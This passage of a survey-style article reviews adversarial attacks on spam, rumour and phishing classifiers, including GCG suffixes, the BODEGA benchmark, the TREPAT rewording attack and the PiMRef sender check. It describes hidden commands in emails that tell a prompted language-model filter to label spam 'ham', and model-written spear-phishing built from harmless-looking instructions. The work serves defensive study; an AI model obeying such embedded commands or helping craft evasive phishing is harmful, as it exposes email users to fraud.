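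The difference between 8% and 11% is only about three messages, so it doesn't show that the new method is more robust. The result also depends heavily on the settings. GCG succeeded 26% of the time with no neurons removed from the copy and 76% of the time with half removed. He and colleagues suggest that removing a quarter of the neurons got rid of irrelevant ones, but on film reviews the same step made the defence slightly worse.

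### Would a spammer use these strings?

In one example from Howe and colleagues, the string comes after the unsubscribe notice in a life-insurance offer, where few readers would look, so it does little harm to the advertisement. It also leaves every link intact, whereas ReinforceBug required a special rule to preserve links.

Checking for unnatural text would be a poor way to detect attacks because ordinary email is already messy. Howe and colleagues measured perplexity in 21 examples from the Spam and Harmless tasks before and after a BEAST attack. The attack raised the highest perplexity within the text in only two examples and the average perplexity in nine. Any threshold strict enough to catch the attack strings would also flag many ordinary messages.

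Access is a bigger obstacle, because GCG needs the filter's weights, which email providers keep private. A spammer could fine-tune a public model on public spam, find strings that fool it, and hope they also fool the provider's filter. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* describes this approach for hate speech. The attacker uses TextFooler to alter posts until a substitute model stops flagging them. The real targets are commercial detectors such as Perspective. Howe and colleagues didn't test whether strings found on one model fool another, so their GCG results apply to an attacker who has the filter or a very close copy.

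RandomToken doesn't need the model's weights, but it changed 55% of the labels in He and colleagues' test with at most 500 tries per message. ROCKET fooled BERT on only 6.5% of Enron messages. One likely reason for the difference is that Pythia, unlike BERT, processes text only from left to right, and these classifiers predict the label from the last token, right next to the added string.

The 55% may also include many legitimate emails that the attack made the filter label as spam. Howe and colleagues attacked both classes, and in one example GCG added words including "debtors", "rheumatoid" and "pharmacological" to an automatic message about a failed download at Enron. Random words are a sign of spam in this data, so RandomToken probably often makes legitimate emails look like spam. If half of the 100 messages were spam, RandomToken may have disguised as little as 10% of the spam, while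 GCG must have disguised at least 90%.

### Other tests of size and of prompted models

Research on related tasks also doesn't show that larger models are consistently more robust. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that rate chatbot answers. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and attacks that insert sentences worked better as model size increased.

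*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) reports the opposite trend for a different threat. It tested 21 models on learning a task from labelled examples in the prompt, with some of the labels wrong. Models with more capacity tolerated more wrong labels, although one with 3 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 7 billion, which the paper attributes to the smaller model having more layers. Tolerance of wrong labels would matter for a filter that takes its examples from users' spam reports, since spammers can file false reports.

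Companies can also use a language model as a filter without fine-tuning it, by describing the task in a prompt. In *SpaLLM-Guard*, Mistral 7B prompted this way caught 94.9% of unaltered spam texts and between 94.9% and 97% of altered ones. Fine-tuning made the models in that study more resistant. But the alterations were probably not adapted to the model the way GCG's strings are, since an attack designed to fool Mistral should not make its spam easier to catch.

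*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) altered 189 phishing emails and tested them on three commercial models. The changes got 4.2% of the emails past GPT-4o, 12.7% past Claude Sonnet 4 and none past Grok-3. But Grok-3 was the least accurate of the three on a balanced set of phishing and legitimate email, at 88% against 95% for GPT-4o. It may have caught every altered email partly because it flags too much email as phishing.

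Prompted filters are vulnerable to commands written into an email, because they receive the email and their instructions as one piece of text. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* describes attackers hiding commands to the model in tiny type or in letters the same colour as the background. A spammer could use this method to tell the model to label an email "ham", without needing the model's weights or a long search for the right tokens.

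## Messages rewritten by language models: rumours on Twitter and phishing email

Most of the attacks described so far leave visible damage, such as misspelled words, missing spaces or strings of unrelated text. Attackers can also use a language model to reword a message in fluent English, which leaves no misspellings for a spelling corrector to fix. This matters most for messages that have to convince their readers, such as false rumours and phishing emails.

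### Four misinformation tasks

*Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2024) introduced BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on classifiers that judge whether a text is credible. It has four tasks, each with about 400 texts for the attacks to alter.

| Task | What the classifier decides | Training texts | Share not credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Whether an article comes from a strongly partisan source | 60,235 | 50% |
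| Propaganda | Whether a sentence from a news article uses a propaganda technique | 12,675 | 29% |
| Fact checking | Whether text from Wikipedia refutes a claim | 172,763 | 51% |
| Rumours | Whether a Twitter thread starts from a rumour | 8,694 | 33% |

In this benchmark, a rumour is information that spreads without a reliable source, so some later prove true. The threads come from a 2019 collection by Han, Gao and Ciravegna about six events between 2013 and 2015, including the Boston marathon bombings and the Germanwings plane crash. People labelled a core set of threads. A program then added others with similar wording, so the labels on those are less certain.

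Przybyła and colleagues joined each opening post and its replies into one text. They trained the classifiers on five of the events and tested them on the sixth, the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo. This is stricter than a random split, because a classifier gains little from learning which names and places went with rumours in the training data. On the unaltered test threads, a bidirectional LSTM reached an F1 score of 0.62 and BERT reached 0.75. Gemma, an open language model from Google, reached 0.76 with 2 billion parameters and 0.72 with 7 billion.

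### One score for evasion and similarity

Attack papers usually set a minimum similarity between the original and altered texts, then count how many labels change. BODEGA instead multiplies three numbers for each altered text:

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic score × character score.

Confusion is 1 if the classifier's label changed and 0 if it didn't. The semantic score comes from BLEURT, a model that rates how closely two sentences match in meaning, from 0 to 1. The character score is

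1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text).

Przybyła and colleagues give the example of an attacker replacing "approaching" with "coming" in the false alert "Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!" The alert has 67 characters and the swap takes 7 single-letter edits, so the character score is 1 − 7/67, or about 0.90. If the label changed and the BLEURT similarity score were 0.85 (an invented figure), the BODEGA score would be 1 × 0.85 × 0.90, or about 0.76.

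The overall score is the average over all texts, with failures scoring 0. BERT-Attack, for example, changed the label on 62% of rumour threads. Its average semantic and character scores on those threads were 0.42 and 0.94, and 0.62 × 0.42 × 0.94 is about 0.25.

The character score suits typos, which readers may miss if the change is small enough, but it penalises rewording. A paraphrase that kept all of the meaning but had a character score of 0.5 could score at most 0.5 overall, even though Twitter users who never saw the original would have nothing to compare it with.

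### Results on rumours

The benchmark's attacks could send unlimited queries, and all but one used the classifier's confidence scores. The table gives results for six of the eight attacks on rumour threads, averaged over the four classifiers. Any change of label counted as a success.

| Attack | What it changes | Labels changed | Semantic score | Character score | BODEGA score | Queries per thread |
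|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | Words, using BERT's suggestions | 62% | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 860 |
| Genetic | Words, by combining promising versions | 53% | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 2,605 |
| PWWS | Words, using a synonym database | 46% | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 1,107 |
| TextFooler | Words, with a grammar check | 46% | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 654 |
| DeepWordBug | Letters | 19% | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 236 |
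| SCPN | The whole text, by paraphrasing | 41% | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 11 |

Of the four tasks, attacks scored lowest on rumours. The best attack scored 0.56 on news, 0.49 on propaganda and 0.57 on fact checking. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that an attacker has to change more of the text in a rumour thread because it contains many posts with separate clues. Tweets also differ from the tidier text that BERT was trained on, which makes BERT's suggested replacements less suitable.

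The researchers also read the 20 highest-scoring alterations for each task, all produced by BERT-Attack against the LSTM. In eight of the 20 rumour threads but only one of the 20 news articles, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply. An article usually makes its point several times, but the replies in a thread seldom repeat the opening post, so one wrong word in that post can change the meaning of the whole thread.

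These averages include ordinary threads that the attack made look like rumours, which is no use to someone spreading a rumour. Przybyła and colleagues therefore also ran the attacks only on rumours the classifier detected. The next table compares the best attack's BODEGA score in the two settings.

| Classifier | Any change of label | Rumours made to look credible |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way LSTM | 0.32 | 0.62 |
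| BERT | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 0.21 | 0.44 |

Against three of the four classifiers, the score roughly doubled when the attacker only had to disguise rumours. The best attack on BERT also needed only 174 queries per thread instead of 4,425. One possible reason is that rumours make up only a third of the training threads, so a classifier may default to the "credible" label once an attack removes the signs of a rumour. Propaganda is also the minority class in its task and was generally easier to disguise, which fits this explanation. On the two tasks with balanced classes, disguising the harmful texts was usually harder.

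DeepWordBug's main result on Enron mail probably overstated the danger from spammers, because it included legitimate mail altered so that the classifier labelled it spam. For Twitter rumours, counting errors in both directions together hides part of the danger.

Larger models were no safer here either. BERT was the hardest classifier to fool on every task except news. On fact checking, the best attack scored 27% higher against the larger Gemma model than against BERT. But the models differed in more than size, because the researchers retrained all of BERT's weights, while for Gemma they trained only a small set of added weights and stored the original weights at reduced precision.

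The benchmark also lets attackers alter every post in a thread, including other people's replies, which they could not do on Twitter. Przybyła and colleagues argue that an attacker could post replies from anonymous accounts. That would let the attacker add text to the thread, but not reword strangers' replies.

### Rewording within 50 tries

Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, limited attackers to 50 queries per text, based on estimates that social media sites accept 10 to 100 posts per user per day. Their attack, TREPAT, uses a language model to suggest the changes:

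1. It splits the text into sentences and phrases, because small language models often leave out parts of long sentences.
2. It asks the model to reword each piece. The researchers tried six instructions, including requests to simplify the text or make it more formal, and six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.
3. It compares each rewording with the original and breaks it into separate changes.
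4. It applies the changes one at a time, keeps the five versions that most reduce the classifier's confidence in the original label, and adds further changes to those until the label flips.
5. If it runs out of changes, it asks the model to reword the best version so far.

In one example, the model rewrote "recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" by replacing "rise of" with "surge in", "is resulting in" with "has caused", and "discontent" with "unease". TREPAT tests these changes separately because one may be enough to change the classifier's decision. Attacks that swap single words couldn't make the first two changes, which replace whole phrases. A safety-trained model would also be unlikely to refuse the instructions, since they only ask for a sentence in other words.

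Fifty queries don't allow much searching. If the rewordings of a thread produced 20 changes, testing each one alone would take 20 queries and leave 30 for the 190 possible pairs. The limit hurts the older attacks more, because all of those in the table except SCPN averaged more than 200 queries per rumour thread. BERT-Attack could use all 50 queries ranking the words of a long text, so the researchers also compared TREPAT with a version of BERT-Attack that chooses words at random.

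Przybyła and colleagues report that TREPAT did better than the other attacks under the query limit, especially on long news articles. They had two linguists compare the meaning and fluency of the altered texts, because automatic similarity scores had matched human judgement poorly in an earlier competition based on BODEGA. The best attacks in that competition swapped single words and often changed the meaning of the whole phrase.

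The query limit makes the test more realistic, but TREPAT still needs the classifier's confidence score after every query, which Twitter users don't see.

### Enron mail in a phishing test

The October 2025 study *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* takes all its legitimate email from the main Enron corpus, not Enron-Spam. For training and a first test, the researchers combined 120,000 Enron emails from 1997 to mid-2001 with 29,500 phishing emails from 2005 to 2014. For a second test, meant to imitate a filter in use, they combined 22,458 Enron emails from 2001 and 2002 with 4,491 phishing emails from 2015 to 2024.

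The second test therefore has much newer phishing, but its legitimate mail is hardly any newer and comes from the same company. It can't show how often the filter would block legitimate mail written today.

The researchers compared two ways of cleaning the text before classification. Basic cleaning puts everything in lower case, removes numbers, symbols and common words, and replaces links and addresses with general labels. Extra cleaning also corrects spelling and splits words that run together, so "apayment" becomes "a payment".

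With extra cleaning, the best classifier, a small neural network, had an F1 score of 99.5% in the first test and 84.4% in the second. Newer phishing doesn't explain all of this fall, because the published scores imply that the share of Enron emails wrongly flagged also rose, from about 0.1% to 5.5%. The first test's Enron mail came from the same period as the training mail and probably included replies to it, whereas the second test's came from around the time of the company's collapse. A year or so of change at one company may have been enough to cause many more false alarms.

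In the second test, this network did slightly better without extra cleaning, with an F1 score of 86.6%, although the study describes extra cleaning as a consistent improvement. Extra cleaning helped the network catch about 136 more phishing emails but made it wrongly flag about 435 more legitimate ones.

The researchers then used typos to attack 498 phishing emails from the second test. When an email fooled the network, they cleaned it a second time and resubmitted it. In the table, "caught in the end" counts both the emails on which the attack failed and those recognised after the second cleaning, as a share of all 498.

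| Attack | Basic cleaning: attack success | Basic cleaning: caught in the end | Extra cleaning: attack success | Extra cleaning: caught in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 69% | 40% | 95% | 78% |
| TextBugger, letter changes only | 60% | 60% | 94% | 57% |
| Pruthi and colleagues' typos | 6% | 87% | 12% | 83% |

After extra cleaning, the network recognised 89% of the DeepWordBug emails that had fooled it, compared with 18% after basic cleaning. But all three attacks had initially fooled the network more often with extra cleaning than with basic cleaning. Over all 498 emails, extra cleaning greatly improved detection under DeepWordBug and slightly reduced it under the other two attacks.

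The attacks also weren't designed to get past the second cleaning. An attacker who could query the complete filter would keep only the misspellings that the spelling corrector failed to fix.

The study also tested its models on phishing emails written by ChatGPT and Llama, and reports that the models were resilient. Spelling correction probably contributed little, because such emails contain few mistakes. All the legitimate mail was written before these language models existed, so a classifier could do well by treating polished modern English as suspicious. However, the study cites an experiment in which a spam detector's accuracy fell from 96% to 78% on spam written by ChatGPT.

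### Checking the sender instead of the wording

*PiMRef* (Liu, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a phishing detector that checks whether the sender is who the email claims. It first renders the email as a reader would see it and extracts the text from that image, which removes hidden characters. A language model with about 340 million parameters then finds any person or organisation the sender claims to represent, and any request to act, such as to click a link.

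PiMRef looks up each claimed organisation in a database that initially covers 3,650 organisations and their email domains. It flags an email if the sender asks the recipient to do something and the sender's domain belongs to none of the claimed organisations. For example, a sender who claims to represent the computer security conference ACM CCS but writes from "ccs.xyz" would fail the domain check. If the sender claims to be a colleague, their domain must match the recipient's.

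A language model can reword that email in many ways, but the attacker still needs the recipient to believe that the conference sent it and can't use the conference's domain. Rewording should therefore have little effect on the check. Forging the official address or taking over a real account would defeat the check. PiMRef relies on mail servers' existing authentication systems to stop forged addresses. Liu and colleagues found that only 10% of phishing emails in one public collection forged the address.

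SpearMail, built to test the detector, is a set of 14,672 phishing emails addressed to 681 real researchers but never sent. A language model read each researcher's public profile, inferred their interests, chose a suitable event or opportunity, and wrote an invitation in the name of a real organisation. The instructions given to the model could look harmless because an attacker can add the malicious link afterwards.

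The table gives the percentage of emails that each detector flagged. For the last column, GPT-4o rearranged the parts of 500 SpearMail emails, such as the greeting and the request, while keeping the claimed sender and the link.

| Detector | Legitimate email | Phishing, 2015–2023 | SpearMail | SpearMail, rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiMRef | 1.2 | 91.2 | 86.4 | 81.0 |
| ChatSpamDetector (GPT-4 with a prompt) | 9.9 | 36.6 | 76.0 | 47.6 |
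| HelpHed (two combined classifiers) | 14.6 | 91.5 | 96.3 | 1.6 |
| D-Fence (several combined classifiers) | 97.1 | 82.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Rspamd | 3.9 | 50.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The paper's abstract gives PiMRef's false-positive rate as 0.81%, but the detailed results give 1.19% and list 0.81% for SpamAssassin.

HelpHed caught more of the original SpearMail emails than PiMRef did, but it missed nearly all of them after they were rearranged, while PiMRef's detection rate fell by only about five percentage points. GPT-4 judged the sender's address from its own general knowledge and could accept a domain that only looked plausible. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite 500 legitimate emails in SpearMail's style. PiMRef flagged none of them, while HelpHed flagged 28%.

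PiMRef handled rewording better than misspelled names. When GPT paraphrased the requests to act, the share that PiMRef recognised fell only from 90% to 88%. When organisations' names were misspelled, PiMRef matched between 73% and 92% of them to the right entry, depending on the type of typo. Readers might also notice a misspelled name, but they could miss it.

SpearMail suits PiMRef well because Liu and colleagues removed 5,758 generated emails that named nonexistent organisations, which PiMRef would have struggled to look up. On another set of 8,308 generated emails, they counted only the 2,529 that imitated real organisations. PiMRef caught 84% of those, but if it missed all the others, it caught only 25% of the full set. An attacker can also leave the sender's identity vague, although that makes the email less convincing.

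PiMRef can't replace a spam filter, because someone advertising pills under their own name makes no false claim about who they are. It also raised 250 false alarms on 90,155 legitimate emails from older collections, including Enron. Many were for newsletters that organisations had sent through another company's domain. Ten senders accounted for 216 of the 250, so a short list of approved addresses would remove most of them.

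### Old training mail and current email

Liu and colleagues trained D-Fence and HelpHed on 10,000 Enron emails and 4,558 phishing emails from a 2005 collection, then tested them on much newer mail. D-Fence flagged 97% of legitimate emails in one test and none of the generated phishing in SpearMail. But it flagged all 87 similar phishing emails that the researchers sent to three volunteers.

This probably happened because D-Fence had learned to recognise emails that had passed through mail servers. Liu and colleagues found that it relied heavily on the number of "Received" headers, which servers add as they relay an email. The Enron and phishing collections probably preserved different numbers of these headers, so the detector learned to tell the archives apart rather than to recognise phishing.

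The most recent test used 1,868 phishing emails that one university received between November 2024 and April 2026. HelpHed caught 62.5% of them, PiMRef 80.5% and ChatSpamDetector 98.1%. The university's Rspamd filter had already flagged all of these emails, so the test excludes phishing that the filter missed.

The detectors also raised false alarms on the 9,369 emails in the volunteers' inboxes. Only 0.42% of the emails HelpHed flagged were phishing, which implies thousands of false alarms. For ChatSpamDetector the figure was 6.85%, which implies more than 1,000. For PiMRef it was 90.3%, which implies about 10 false alarms alongside six real phishing emails and 87 that the researchers had sent. Without those 87, most of PiMRef's alarms would have been false, although 10 in more than 9,000 emails is still few.

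Enron-Spam is also out of date, since its newest spam is from September 2005. A filter trained on it can rely on odd spelling to detect spam, which doesn't help with fluent spam. An industry report cited by Liu and colleagues found AI-generated content in 82.6% of phishing emails. If that is even roughly right, a test set with no such emails leaves out most phishing emails.

Rewriting the old spam with a language model would only partly update the test. A filter could still catch the new versions by detecting that they weren't Enron mail, so it would seem to resist rewording without having learned anything about fluent spam. Rewriting only the spam would also let the filter learn to identify it by the language model's style. Researchers would have to rewrite the legitimate mail in the same style, as Liu and colleagues did in their test, and add recent legitimate mail from many organisations.
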